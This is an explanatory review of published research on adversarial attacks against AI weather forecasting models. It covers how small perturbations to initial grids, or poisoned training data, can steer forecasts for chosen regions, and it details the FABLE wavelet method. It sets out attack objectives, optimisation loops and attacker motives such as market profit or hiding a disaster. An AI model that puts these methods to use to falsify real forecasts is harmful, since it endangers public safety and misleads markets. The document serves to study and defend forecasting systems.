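# Localized targeted attacks on AI weather forecasts: what attackers could do and what harm could follow

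## How AI weather forecasts are made and what an attacker could change

An AI weather model is a neural network that learns from decades of past weather to predict future weather from the current state of the atmosphere. In the past few years, such models have come to rival or beat physics-based models, the traditional programs that solve the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. Any forecast depends on the numbers the model starts from. In 2025, several research groups showed that small, calculated changes to those numbers can make an AI model predict weather that an attacker chooses. A localized targeted attack changes the forecast only for chosen places and times, for example by making the model predict a downpour over one farming region.

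Every published attack of this kind ran on stored weather data, not on a live forecast service. In *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a 2026 white paper for the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic write that they know of no case outside theoretical settings.

### From instruments to a grid

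ECMWF supplies global forecasts to the national weather services of its member states. It receives around 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system, according to *From space to forecast* by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most observations come from around 90 satellite instruments, which detect radiation from which software infers temperature and humidity. Others come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys, and these readings also help to calibrate the satellites and reveal their biases.

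A forecast model of the usual kind cannot start from this pile of readings, which fall at scattered places and times, leave gaps and all contain errors. Data assimilation turns them into a complete grid. It begins with a short forecast, made some hours earlier, of what the weather should be now, and nudges that forecast toward the new measurements. ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the result as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical errors of each ingredient. For one temperature at one point the sum is short:

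$$x_a = \frac{\sigma_o^2\,x_b + \sigma_b^2\,x_o}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

Here $x_b$ is the short forecast, $x_o$ is the measurement, and $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$ are the typical sizes of their errors. Suppose the short forecast gives 10 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer reads 12 °C with a typical error of 2 °C. The blended value is 10.4 °C. An attacker who raised the thermometer reading by 1 °C would raise the blended value by only 0.2 °C. The real calculation adjusts the whole atmosphere at once. ECMWF does this with a method called 4D-Var, which uses measurements from different places and times and keeps the result consistent with physical laws.

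Meteorologists call the finished grid the analysis. The forecast model uses it as its initial state, and the published attacks alter it. ECMWF repeats the blending every 12 hours, each time starting from a forecast made from the previous grid, so a false value in one grid can also affect later ones.

### From the grid to a forecast

AI weather models learn from an archive of such grids. The usual one is ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which gives hourly estimates for the whole globe from 1940 to the present on a 31-kilometre grid. Three of the best-known models trained on it:

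- FourCastNet, which Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, introduced, is a very fast network from a team led by the chip company NVIDIA.
- GraphCast, the work of Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, is a Google DeepMind model that passes information between points on a mesh covering the Earth.
- GenCast, which Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, built at the same company, is a diffusion model: it starts each step from random noise and refines the noise into a plausible weather map.

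| Model | Starts from | Length of a step | Variables per grid point | Time to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | one state | 6 hours | 20 | one week in under 2 seconds |
| GraphCast | two states, 6 hours apart | 6 hours | 227 | 10 days in under a minute |
| GenCast | two states, 12 hours apart | 12 hours | 84 | 15 days in about 8 minutes |

All three use a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, roughly 28 kilometres at the equator. GraphCast's grid has 1,038,240 points, and a single weather state contains about 236 million numbers.

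All of these models forecast in steps. GraphCast predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step, repeating this 40 times for a ten-day forecast. A change to the first input therefore affects every later step and can grow. GenCast also works in steps, but its random noise makes each run produce a different forecast. Many runs form an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is.

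ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS, went into full operation on 25 February 2025 and runs alongside its physics-based system (*An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). In May 2026 ECMWF moved to a second version of the AIFS and stopped running several experimental models, including FourCastNet. A successful attack on FourCastNet is therefore not an attack on the forecasts ECMWF now issues. But the AIFS shares the same general design, in that it was trained on ERA5, starts from the analysis and steps forward from its own predictions.

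### From a forecast to a decision

National weather services combine the global forecast with local observations and their own expertise, and other people act on the result. Price and colleagues describe a standard rule for such decisions, which is that preparing for an event is worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. In their example, stocking relief supplies costs a twentieth of the loss that a heatwave would otherwise cause, so a 5% chance of a heatwave is enough to justify stocking them.

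The rule gives a rough idea of how much of an ensemble an attacker would have to change. ECMWF's AI ensemble contains 51 forecasts. If a planner takes the probability of a heatwave to be the share of forecasts that show it, an attacker could cross the 5% threshold by adding a false heatwave to three of them. To hide a real heatwave from the same planner, the attacker would have to remove it from all but two of the forecasts that show it. Creating a false alarm therefore looks easier than hiding a heatwave at this threshold, but the reverse is true for decisions that need near certainty. Nobody has tried either attack on this ensemble.

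### How a small change can have a large effect

An adversarial example is an input slightly altered to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The well-known early cases came from image recognition, where changes too small for a person to notice made networks misclassify pictures.

Attackers find such changes by computing gradients, which engineers also use to train the network. A network's output depends on its weights, the internal numbers set during training (GraphCast has 36.7 million). During training, a program computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the error would change for a small change in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the input instead.

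Let $J(X)$ be whatever the attacker cares about, say the predicted rain over Iowa on Thursday when the model starts from the grid $X$. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change that the attacker adds to the grid,

$$J(X+\delta) \approx J(X) + \sum_i \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i}\,\delta_i$$

Each term in the sum is the change in one input value multiplied by that value's entry in the gradient. Random changes mostly cancel, since some raise the forecast rain and others lower it. An attacker who knows the gradient can choose the signs of the changes so that they all raise it. If all $n$ inputs had equal influence, these aligned changes would have about $\sqrt{n}$ times the effect of random ones of the same size, or about 15,000 times for one GraphCast state. The true factor is smaller, because inputs from most of the globe have little effect on the forecast for Thursday's rain in Iowa.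 Still, this is why many changes, each too small to stand out from measurement error, can together make the model forecast a storm.

The formula holds only for small changes, so attackers work in small steps. They run the model, measure how far the forecast is from the one they want, compute the gradient of that distance, and shift the input slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the total change exceeds the perturbation budget, the limit that lets it pass for ordinary error, they scale it back. Then they repeat the process. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a loop of this kind to FourCastNet. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) adapts it for GenCast, because the effect of a given change on that model's forecast depends on the random noise in each run.

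FourCastNet's developers had already tried adding random noise to its input. The average of the noisy forecasts stayed close to the forecast without noise, a result Arif and colleagues cite as a contrast. This is limited evidence of stability, because individual forecasts can vary widely even when their average barely changes.

Unlike an image recognition model, a weather model that responds strongly to a small change in its input may be right about the atmosphere, because real weather is sensitive to small differences (the "butterfly effect"). *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to look for physically plausible variations in the atmosphere, and distinguishes these from adversarial perturbations, which exploit quirks of the model. The distinction matters less to the victim of an attack, because the attacker's change exists only in the data,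 so the forecast is wrong in both cases.

Physics-based models also start from a grid that someone could falsify, but Mahendran and colleagues consider it much harder to calculate an effective perturbation for them. They argue that the search would take too much time and computing to be feasible. Gradients are easy to compute for a neural network because its training depends on them.

### What the attacker knows about the model

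The loop above requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its trained weights. An attacker with grey-box access knows only part of this, such as the training method. An attacker with black-box access has only the model's inputs and outputs.

Attackers can often get white-box access to AI weather models because the weights are free to download. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) lists GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet, Microsoft's Aurora and the IBM and NASA model Prithvi-WxC among those with public weights. If a forecast service kept its weights private, an attacker would need a black-box attack. These attacks usually work by trial and error, and a service produces a new forecast only once per time step. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 trials, a low number for such methods, would take about 500 days at 12-hour intervals. An attacker could instead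 train an imitation of the model on the service's past forecasts and use the imitation's gradients. Imgrund and colleagues expect this to be slow too, because the attacker cannot choose the original model's inputs.

### Corrupting the training data instead

Attacks at forecast time leave the model unchanged. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, which introduces a fault into the model's weights.

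*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Federated Learning for Temperature Forecasting* (Chichifoi, Merizzi and Colajanni, 2025) tested poisoning in federated learning, which lets several institutions train one model without sharing their raw data. Each institution trains a copy on its own data and sends the weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the average back. The researchers divided a map of European temperatures for 2015 to 2020 into nine tiles, one for each of nine simulated participants, and trained a small network to predict temperature three hours ahead. Without poisoning, its forecasts were off by 1.5 °C on average, with almost no warm or cold bias.

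In one attack, corrupt participants subtracted 2 °C from the temperatures that their copies of the shared model learned to predict. A single corrupt participant, active from the start, made the shared model's forecasts 1.9 °C too cold on average. Five made them 2.1 °C too cold. In the other attack, which was local, corrupt participants put a square of extreme heat in one corner of their target maps. Five corrupt participants out of nine raised the mean squared error from 4.1 to 22.2, but one or three barely changed it.

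The cold-bias effect is surprisingly large. If one participant in nine is 2 °C off, averaging should dilute the error to about 0.2 °C. Chichifoi and colleagues attribute the effect's strength to repetition, since the same bias enters the average every round, but the honest participants also pull the average back every round. Their test of a defence is puzzling too. They replaced the plain average with a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values first, and the cold bias nearly vanished even with five corrupt participants out of nine, more than the trimming could have removed. Against the heat patch, the trimmed mean made the attack worse, and a single corrupt participant drove the error to 15.8. Poisoning of shared training looks like a real possibility, but another group needs to repeat the experiments to check the sizes of the effects.

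Global models such as GraphCast are harder to attack by poisoning their training data. Mahendran and colleagues point out that this data is mostly well-documented historical data such as ERA5, where alterations would be easy to spot, and that tampering with it affects only models that haven't been trained yet. Poisoning also causes a persistent error, which might suit an attacker who wants every forecast for a region to be too cold, but would be of little use to one who wants a false forecast of rain on a particular day.

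### Goals, capabilities and constraints

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants, can do and cannot do. Imgrund and colleagues divide theirs into goals, capabilities and constraints, and these categories also fit the other forecast-time attacks.

**Goals.** An attacker with a particular place in mind could want any of several things from the forecast.

| Goal | Example | Who might want it |
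|---|---|---|
| Invent an event | heavy rain over farmland that will stay dry | a commodity trader; someone seeking disruption |
| Hide an event | a cyclone that fades from the forecast before landfall | a hostile state |
| Move an event | a hurricane track that misses the city in its path | a hostile state |
| Change its timing or strength | a heatwave that seems to come late, or mild | an energy trader; a hostile state |
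| Shift one variable | too little wind over a region with wind farms | an energy trader; a saboteur |

Deng and colleagues describe how a trader could profit from a false forecast of rain in a major farming region. Farmers delay planting or change their irrigation, markets react, and the attacker gains from investments made in advance. Mahendran and colleagues add that predictions of climate and flood risk affect insurance costs and property prices. A trader needs the forecast error to be in the right place and direction, and needs other people to believe the forecast, but only until the trade is closed.

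A hostile state may have more patience and greater resources. Imgrund and colleagues think the attack is beyond typical cybercriminals and suits well-resourced actors, including governments, some of which operate their own weather satellites. Such an actor might try to cause physical harm by hiding a coming disaster from the forecast until it is too late to prepare. An attacker who only wants disruption has the easiest task, because a false forecast of disaster would cause it in almost any large city.

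**Capabilities.** The forecast-time studies assume that the attacker has white-box access and can make small changes to the initial state. They give much less detail on how an attacker would gain the ability to make those changes. False values could enter at the instruments, in transmission, at ground facilities or through an outside data supplier, and an insider could help at any of these points. Satellites get the most attention because they provide around 90% of the data that goes into assimilation. Arif and colleagues cite the 2014 cyberattack on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which compromised four of the agency's websites and temporarily disrupted its satellite imagery. The attack shows that intruders have reached a weather agency's systems, but cutting off images is very different from planting calculated values in them.

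**Constraints.** An attacker's changes must pass the checks of weather services, which compare each reading with its neighbours, with earlier readings and with the value they expect, and reject those that differ too much. The accepted readings still contain error, so a perturbation small enough to pass for that error can go undetected. Researchers represent this limit as a perturbation budget, which they define in different ways. Deng and colleagues add up the absolute size of all the changes and check whether the altered grid keeps its natural patterns in space and time. Imgrund and colleagues cap the spread of the changes for each variable and require them to average zero. Arif and colleagues confine the changes to chosen variables and regions and penalise abrupt jumps.

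These budgets all apply to the grid, after assimilation has averaged the data. A small change on the grid may therefore require a much larger one at the sensor. In the thermometer example, changing the grid by 0.2 °C took a change of 1 °C at the instrument.

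## A false rain forecast for one region: why local attacks differ from general ones

Deng and colleagues chose Iowa, in the middle of the US farm belt, for their example of a trader who profits from a false rain forecast. They altered stored precipitation data for North America, the input to a research model called CLCRN, and the model then forecast heavy rain around Iowa. But the attack also changed the input noticeably at places outside the target, which made the tampering easier to see.

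An attacker can make a forecast wrong fairly easily, but confining the error to Iowa is harder because the attacker has to use part of the perturbation budget to keep the forecast for Nebraska, Illinois and everywhere else unchanged.

### Untargeted, semi-targeted and targeted attacks

Attacks on image classifiers aim for either a particular wrong label or any wrong label. This division fits forecasts poorly because a forecast is a set of numbers, each of which can be wrong by a little or a lot. Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) instead proposed three categories for forecasts in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, and Deng and colleagues use them for weather.

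In the formulas below, $f$ is the forecast model, $x$ its input and $\delta$ the perturbation. $D$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between two forecasts, for example as the average squared difference.

An untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from the true outcome $y$:

$$\max_{\delta \in D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

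The attacker cannot control the size or direction of the error. Heinrich and colleagues point out that the result may be so unrealistic that people easily recognise it as an error. The formula also requires $y$, which lies in the future when the attacker has to act. Deng and colleagues therefore replace $y$ with the model's original forecast, which an attacker with white-box access can compute.

A semi-targeted attack still looks for a large error, but keeps the forecast between limits $a$ and $b$ that the attacker has chosen:

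$$\max_{\delta \in D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \le f(x+\delta) \le b$$

The trader might ask for as much false rain as possible without making a forecaster suspicious. To keep the forecast within the permitted range, Heinrich and colleagues subtract 1,000 times the size of any violation from the attacker's score. An attacker could also use other constraints, such as requiring only that the forecast be too high.

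A targeted attack brings the forecast as close as possible to values $y^*$ that the attacker has written down in advance:

$$\min_{\delta \in D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y^*\big)$$

*Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of general-purpose forecasting models, treats the first and third formulas as one optimisation problem in which the attacker can flip a sign to switch from moving away from the original forecast to moving toward a target. The same gradient method therefore works for both goals, though they are not equally demanding.

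### A target that changes only one place

None of these formulas mentions geography. The target $y^*$ could be an entire false weather map, and in the FourCastNet attack by Arif and colleagues it is. For a localized attack, Deng and colleagues build the target from the original forecast $\hat{Y}$:

$$\hat{Y}' = \hat{Y} + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = 0 \text{ outside the chosen places and times}$$

The target is a copy of the real forecast with one patch altered. For temperature on the North American grid, the researchers picked a large US city and the fifth or sixth day of a 12-day forecast. If the city's forecast was below the median for the dataset, they raised it by 9 to 10 °C, and if it was above the median, they lowered it by as much. They changed the neighbouring days by less, so that the false warming or cooling would build up and fade instead of appearing for a single day.

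For rain, the attack replaced an ordinary forecast with a value from the top 5% of the dataset. Where the forecast already showed extreme rain, the attack replaced it with a value from the lowest quarter, which in this dataset means no rain.

An attack can be local in where it changes the input (a local perturbation) or in where it changes the forecast (a local target). Arif and colleagues limit the attacker to changing the input within a region, but they don't restrict where the forecast changes. Deng and colleagues restrict where the forecast changes, and most of the methods they test may change the input anywhere on the map. The two restrictions can conflict because weather moves. The most effective way to make a model falsely forecast rain over Iowa next week may be to alter the input far upwind of Iowa.

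An attack can also target one place without trying to keep the forecast unchanged elsewhere. Imgrund and colleagues give an example in which the attacker tries only to raise the lowest forecast wind speed in a box around London. This objective doesn't penalize changes outside the box, such as a false gale over Paris. When they used this kind of objective to hide the eastern part of a heatwave, forecast temperatures also fell in the areas next to the target.

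### Two towns and two inputs

A small example shows how much less an attacker can change the forecast for one town when the forecast for another must stay the same. A model has two inputs, and the attacker can raise or lower each by at most 1. If the attacker changes the inputs by $a$ and $b$, the forecast for town A moves by $2a+b$ and the forecast for town B moves by $a+2b$.

An untargeted attacker sets $a=b=1$, and both forecasts move by 3. An attacker who wants to move A and leave B untouched needs $a+2b=0$, which means $b=-a/2$. The forecast for A then moves by

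$$2a+b = 2a-\tfrac{a}{2} = 1.5a$$

and since $a$ can be at most 1, it moves by at most 1.5. Leaving B alone has cost the attacker half of the effect on A, because the second input now has to cancel the first one's effect on B instead of adding to its effect on A.

The attacker can move A further by letting B move too. If B may move by $t$, with $t$ no more than 3, then A can move by $1.5+t/2$. Moving A by the full 3 while holding B still requires raising the limit on each input from 1 to 2.

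How far the attacker can move A's forecast without moving B's depends on how differently the two forecasts respond to the same input changes. Suppose B's forecast moved by $1.9a+1.1b$, almost the same as A's. With B held still and the original limit of 1, the attacker could move A by only about 0.16. If the two forecasts responded identically, the attacker could not change one without changing the other. Neighbouring grid points tend to have similar weather, so the hard part of a local attack is likely to be the edge of the target, where the forecast has to change on one side of a line and stay the same on the other.

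A real model has many more inputs, but also many more places where the forecast must stay the same. CLCRN reads 12 daily maps of 1,320 points and produces 12 more. The attacker can therefore change 15,840 input values but, if the whole target has to hold exactly, must match 15,840 forecast values. In a linear model like the one for the two towns, equal numbers would normally leave just one perturbation that works, and the attacker could not control how large or strange it was. Attackers therefore accept an approximate match, so how they measure the mismatch matters.

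### How to tell whether a local attack worked

Deng and colleagues judge an attack on its effect and on its stealth. The effect has two parts:

- In-target error is the absolute difference between the manipulated forecast and the attacker's wanted values, at the chosen places and times.
- Out-target error is the absolute difference between the manipulated forecast and the original forecast everywhere else.

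The first measure of stealth is closeness, the absolute difference between the altered input and the real one. Lower values are better for the attacker on all three measures.

The two towns show how these measures can disagree. Say the attacker wants A to rise by 2 and B to stay put.

| Changes $(a, b)$ | A moves by | B moves by | In-target error | Out-target error | Total input change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
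| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The attack in the second row hits the target at town A exactly with the smallest change to the input, but it also changes the forecast for town B. The attack in the third row doesn't change B's forecast, but it misses the target at A and needs a larger change to the input. Which attack is better for the attacker depends on whether anyone in B would notice a changed forecast.

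A altered input can stay close to the original and still look unnatural, so closeness alone is a poor measure of stealth. Temperature varies smoothly from place to place and from day to day. If an attacker raises some points by one degree and lowers their neighbors by the same amount, each value may be plausible while the map as a whole looks speckled. Deng and colleagues therefore also check two kinds of correlation in the input.

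The program measures correlation in space with Moran's I, a single number for how much nearby places resemble each other. For every pair of places, it multiplies one place's difference from the map's average temperature by the other's. The product is positive if both places are warmer or both are colder than average, and negative if one is warmer and the other colder. The program adds up the products, giving nearby pairs more weight by dividing each product by the distance between the two places, and then divides the total by the overall variation in the map. A map with a warm south and a cool north scores high, while shuffling the same temperatures at random brings the score close to zero.

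To measure correlation in time, they use lag autocorrelation, which compares the series of values at one place with the same series shifted by some number of days, called the lag. A warm day usually follows a warm day, so temperature autocorrelation is high at a lag of one day and lower at longer lags. An attacker who added a degree on even days and subtracted one on odd days would weaken the autocorrelation at a lag of one day.

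In both cases, the score is the average difference between the altered input and the real one. If the real map has a low Moran's I, the altered map should too. The longer lags carry little information because a 12-day window contains only one pair of days 11 days apart.

These measures have two gaps that matter for the trader in the Iowa scenario. First, both correlation checks apply to the input, so neither tests whether the false forecast looks natural. On the North American grid, the target changes a single grid point and leaves its neighbours as they were, so a perfect attack would produce an isolated hot spot about 110 kilometres across from north to south. A forecaster might well find that suspicious. Second, out-target error combines the errors everywhere else into one total. The same total could come from a faint change over the whole continent, which nobody would notice, or from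 a false storm over Nebraska.

### Testing existing attacks on a North American model

Before proposing FABLE, a method that hides its changes in fine-scale detail, Deng and colleagues tested whether existing attacks could falsify a forecast for one region. They used the forecasting model CLCRN with daily data from the North American Land Data Assimilation System, which covers the continent with 1,320 points spaced one degree apart. The model was trained on data from 1979 to 2015, and the attacks were run on stored data from 2020 onward.

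Deng and colleagues compared random noise with three gradient-based attacks. None of the four methods was designed for local targets, so they adapted each one to use the altered copy of the forecast as its target.

| Attack | First used on | How it changes the input |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | general baseline | tries several random changes |
| TAAOWPF | wind power forecasts | moves every value by the same small step in the helpful direction, over and over |
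| STPGD | traffic forecasts | takes the same steps, but only at the places with the most influence |
| ALA | renewable energy forecasts | adapts the size of each step to each value |

For precipitation, random noise did poorly at producing the target forecast. The three gradient attacks did better. Larger budgets brought them closer to the target, but also increased the error outside it and made the altered inputs less like the originals.

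The loss in closeness is expected, since a larger budget permits larger changes. The rise in out-target error is harder to explain, because in the two-town example a larger budget makes it easier to keep B's forecast unchanged. Part of the reason may be that these attacks minimise the total mismatch, so they allow some error at B if it brings A closer to its target. Suppose such an attacker wants to move A by 3 and B by nothing, and minimises the sum of the squared errors. As the limit on each input grows, the unwanted change at B rises and then falls. With a limit of 0.2, both towns move by 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, A moves by 1.2 and B by 0.9. With a limit of 1, A moves by 1.8 and B by 0.6, and with a limit of 2, A moves by the full 3 and B does not move.

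Deng and colleagues report only the rise. Their budgets may have been too small to reach the point where it reverses, or their attacks may have been too crude. Their step size is proportional to the budget, so attacks with bigger budgets take coarser steps. Two of the three gradient attacks also move each value by a full step even where that value hardly affects the target. If this crudeness is the cause, the trade-off comes more from the methods than from the weather model, and a better method could reduce it.

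In attacks aimed at a point near New York City, random noise changed the input across the whole continent and was the least stealthy. ALA made smaller changes than the other two gradient attacks, and STPGD was slightly stealthier than TAAOWPF because it left the input unchanged in some places. All three gradient attacks had similar errors inside and outside the target.

Near New York, random noise surprisingly came about as close to the attacker's desired forecast as the gradient attacks did, although its out-target error was far worse. One of several random tries may have happened to suit that location, but such luck does not extend to the other 1,319 points. Measuring only the error at the chosen city would make random noise look like a competent attack, so the out-target error is needed to tell the two apart.

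Deng and colleagues switched to temperature to check correlations, because daily rain is patchy and has little correlation to preserve. They compared real and altered inputs from January 2021 to March 2023. TAAOWPF and STPGD distorted the correlations in both space and time. ALA kept the correlation in time close to the original but changed Moran's I, which measures correlation in space. A defender could track both measures, but an attack would be conspicuous only if it changed them more than normal day-to-day weather does.

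CLCRN is a weak stand-in for a leading model, at least for rain. Its precipitation forecasts were off by 0.081 kilograms per square metre on average, and the average precipitation in the whole dataset is 0.083, so a forecast of no rain anywhere would have been about as accurate. The attacks can still be compared with each other because they were all tested on the same model, but the test is better evidence about attack methods than about the models that weather services use.

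### When a local error is worth the trouble

The most obvious reason to keep an error local is to avoid detection. Arif and colleagues tried an attack on FourCastNet with no limits on the perturbation, and they call it impractical because a meteorologist could readily notice many variables developing in unexpected ways. Observers can also check a forecast against new measurements within hours. They can see an error that is present everywhere, but if the forecast is wrong only over one region five days from now, there may be nothing to notice until the fifth day.

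Profit is another reason to keep the error local. An uncontrolled error might add rain in Iowa and remove it in Illinois, which could leave the expected harvest, and so the price, about the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar motive for tropical cyclones, with an example in which an attacker shifts the forecast track of Hurricane Maria toward a region full of oil refineries and profits from the turmoil in the energy market. The attacker has to change the forecast in two places, removing the storm from one track and adding it to another. The paper's method for altering the model's input penalizes any change in the forecast away from those two tracks.

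They also tried a more direct attack, which shows why keeping an attack local is a disadvantage. They altered GraphCast's finished forecast rather than its input, before the forecast reached TempestExtremes, a program that looks for cyclones in forecast data. They tested this on stored three-day forecasts of storms from 2019 to 2024. One version concentrated its changes near the real and false storm tracks, and the other did not.

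The concentrated version reproduced 56% of the false tracks, counting a track as reproduced if at least half of its points matched. About 5% of the tracks that the program then found were false alarms that the attacker had not asked for. Without the concentration, the attack reproduced only 7% of the tracks, and the false alarms rose to 53%. Keeping the changes local made this attack better at its main job, whereas it made the attack on the two towns worse. The results differ because an attacker who edits the forecast directly can change it for Iowa without touching Illinois, while one who has to work through the weather model must change inputs that each affect many places. Direct editing needs a different break-in, because the attacker has to reach the forecast after the model has produced it.

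Some attackers don't need to confine their errors to one region. An attacker who wants people to stop trusting a forecast service may accept errors across the whole map, and Imgrund and colleagues list loss of public trust as a possible harm. Locality also matters less when the victim looks at only one place. If a company's software reads the forecast for a single wind farm and nobody there checks the rest of the map, the attacker can ignore the out-target error and, in the two-town example, move A by 3 instead of 1.5. The attacker still has to get past any checks the forecast service makes.

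An attacker seeking profit does not always need an exact value either. A trader who gains from any forecast of heavy rain can use a semi-targeted attack, with a lower limit at the amount of rain that makes the market react and an upper limit at the amount where the forecast stops being believable. This range gives the attacker more freedom than a target of exactly 40 millimetres, and the attacker can use some of that freedom to avoid changing the forecast elsewhere.

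Causing general errors may also require less knowledge of the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) reports that untargeted attacks on a model that predicts series such as traffic, river flow and births are easy to construct without knowing the model. With a detector in place to catch tampering, a worst-case attack raised the average error almost sixfold for San Francisco traffic, by 14% for river flow, and by less than 1% for US births. These series are not weather maps, and the study leaves steering the model toward a specific false prediction to future work. The trader in the Iowa scenario needs that steering, which Deng and colleagues achieved only with full access to the model.

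## FABLE: hiding the input changes in fine-scale detail

The older attacks could steer CLCRN's forecast for one place, but they changed the input in ways a defender might notice. Deng and colleagues built FABLE ("Forecast Alteration By Localized targeted advErsarial attack") to make the changes harder to notice. It needs the same white-box access and repeats the same kind of loop, but it splits the input into broad patterns and fine detail, changes mostly the detail, and then recombines them, rather than adjusting temperatures or rain amounts directly.

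### A wavelet step on two numbers

A wavelet transform rewrites data as averages and differences. FABLE uses the simplest kind, the Haar wavelet. Suppose one place has a temperature of 10 °C on Monday and 12 °C on Tuesday. The Haar step turns these two numbers into two others:

$$a = \frac{10+12}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 15.56 \qquad d = \frac{10-12}{\sqrt{2}} \approx -1.41$$

The smooth coefficient $a$ is the average of the two days multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$, and the detail coefficient $d$ measures the difference between them. The step loses no information, because $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ gives back 10 and $(a-d)/\sqrt{2}$ gives back 12.

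An attacker can change either coefficient. Adding 1.41 to $a$ warms both days by a degree, to 11 and 13. Adding 1.41 to $d$ warms Monday by a degree and cools Tuesday by a degree, so both days are 11 and the average doesn't change.

FABLE takes this step in three directions: between consecutive times, between adjacent rows of the map, and between adjacent columns. This turns each block of eight values (two times, two rows and two columns) into eight coefficients. Coefficients of the same type from every block form a frequency band. Each of the eight bands is named with three letters, one for each direction, where L stands for an average and H for a difference. LLL is a blurred copy of the input, and HHH contains only the patterns that alternate in all three directions, like a chessboard that swaps its colours every day.

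### The attack loop

FABLE starts with the original forecast and the attacker's altered copy of it, then searches for coefficients that lead the model to the altered copy:

1. Split the input into the eight bands.
2. Rebuild the input from the current coefficients and run the forecast model on it.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective below with respect to the coefficients, and shift them a little in the direction that lowers it.
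4. Rebuild the input again and clip it, which means pulling back any value that has moved further than the cap allows.
5. Repeat from step 2, up to 1,000 times.

With $C_b$ for the original coefficients in band $b$, $C'_b$ for the altered ones, and $x'$ for the input rebuilt from them, the objective is

$$\min_{C'}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),\, \hat{Y}'\big) + \lambda \sum_b \omega_b \,\lVert C_b - C'_b \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

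The first term is the distance between the manipulated forecast and the attacker's target. It covers the whole map, so it also penalizes errors outside the chosen place. The second term penalizes every change to a coefficient, with a weight $\omega_b$ that depends on the band. $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and $\epsilon$ is the cap.

| Bands | What they record | Penalty weight |
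|---|---|---|
| LLL | the average of each block | left unchanged |
| HLL, LHL, LLH | differences in one direction | 0.8 |
| HHL, HLH, LHH | differences in two directions | 0.5 |
| HHH | differences in all three directions | 0.2 |

Because FABLE leaves LLL unchanged, the changes within each block of eight values must add up to zero, apart from the effect of clipping. If FABLE warms one point, it has to cool others in the same block, so it cannot make a whole region slightly warmer.

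Limiting changes in the smooth bands makes the attack less effective. When Deng and colleagues varied the penalties on 96 samples of North American temperature, allowing more change in those bands brought the forecast closer to the target and reduced the error elsewhere, but it also moved the input further from the original and disturbed its correlations more. The forecast model seems to respond most to broad changes, which FABLE avoids.

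### What the two theorems prove

Deng and colleagues support their preference for fine detail with two theorems about a one-dimensional signal, such as a series of temperatures at one place.

The first theorem concerns autocorrelation, the measure of correlation over time. Take a series of length $T$ with smooth coefficients $C^L_k$ and detail coefficients $C^H_k$, and let an attacker change each coefficient of one type by at most $\eta$. The proof adds up the changes in autocorrelation over all shifts and derives an upper bound for each type of attack:

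$$B_{\text{smooth}} = \eta\left(\tfrac{T}{2}+1\right)\sum_k |C^L_k| + R \qquad B_{\text{detail}} = \eta\left(\tfrac{T}{2}+1\right)\sum_k |C^H_k| + R$$

The remainder $R$ is the same in both bounds. If the smooth coefficients are larger in total than the detail coefficients, as they are for most natural signals, the bound for detail changes is lower.

The proof measures autocorrelation by multiplying each value by the shifted value and summing the products. In the Monday and Tuesday example, the original pair gives $10^2+12^2=244$ with no shift and $10\times12=120$ with a shift of one day. The smooth change, to 11 and 13, raises these sums by 46 and 23. The detail change, to 11 and 11, lowers the first sum by only 2 and raises the second by only 1.

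But this result depends on using the raw values, whereas the usual definition of autocorrelation subtracts the average first. Under that definition, making both days a degree warmer changes nothing, while the detail change erases the difference between the days. The usual definition therefore reverses the theorem's ranking for uniform warming. A pure detail change can also weaken the correlation from one day to the next, for example by adding a degree on even days and subtracting one on odd days.

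The theorem also compares upper bounds rather than actual changes. The proof derives these bounds by adding up absolute values, and there may be no perturbation that reaches either one. A smaller upper bound for detail changes therefore doesn't guarantee that a particular detail change does less damage than a particular smooth one. A corollary extends the comparison to three dimensions, but only for shifts along one axis at a time, so it doesn't cover Moran's I, which compares places in every direction.

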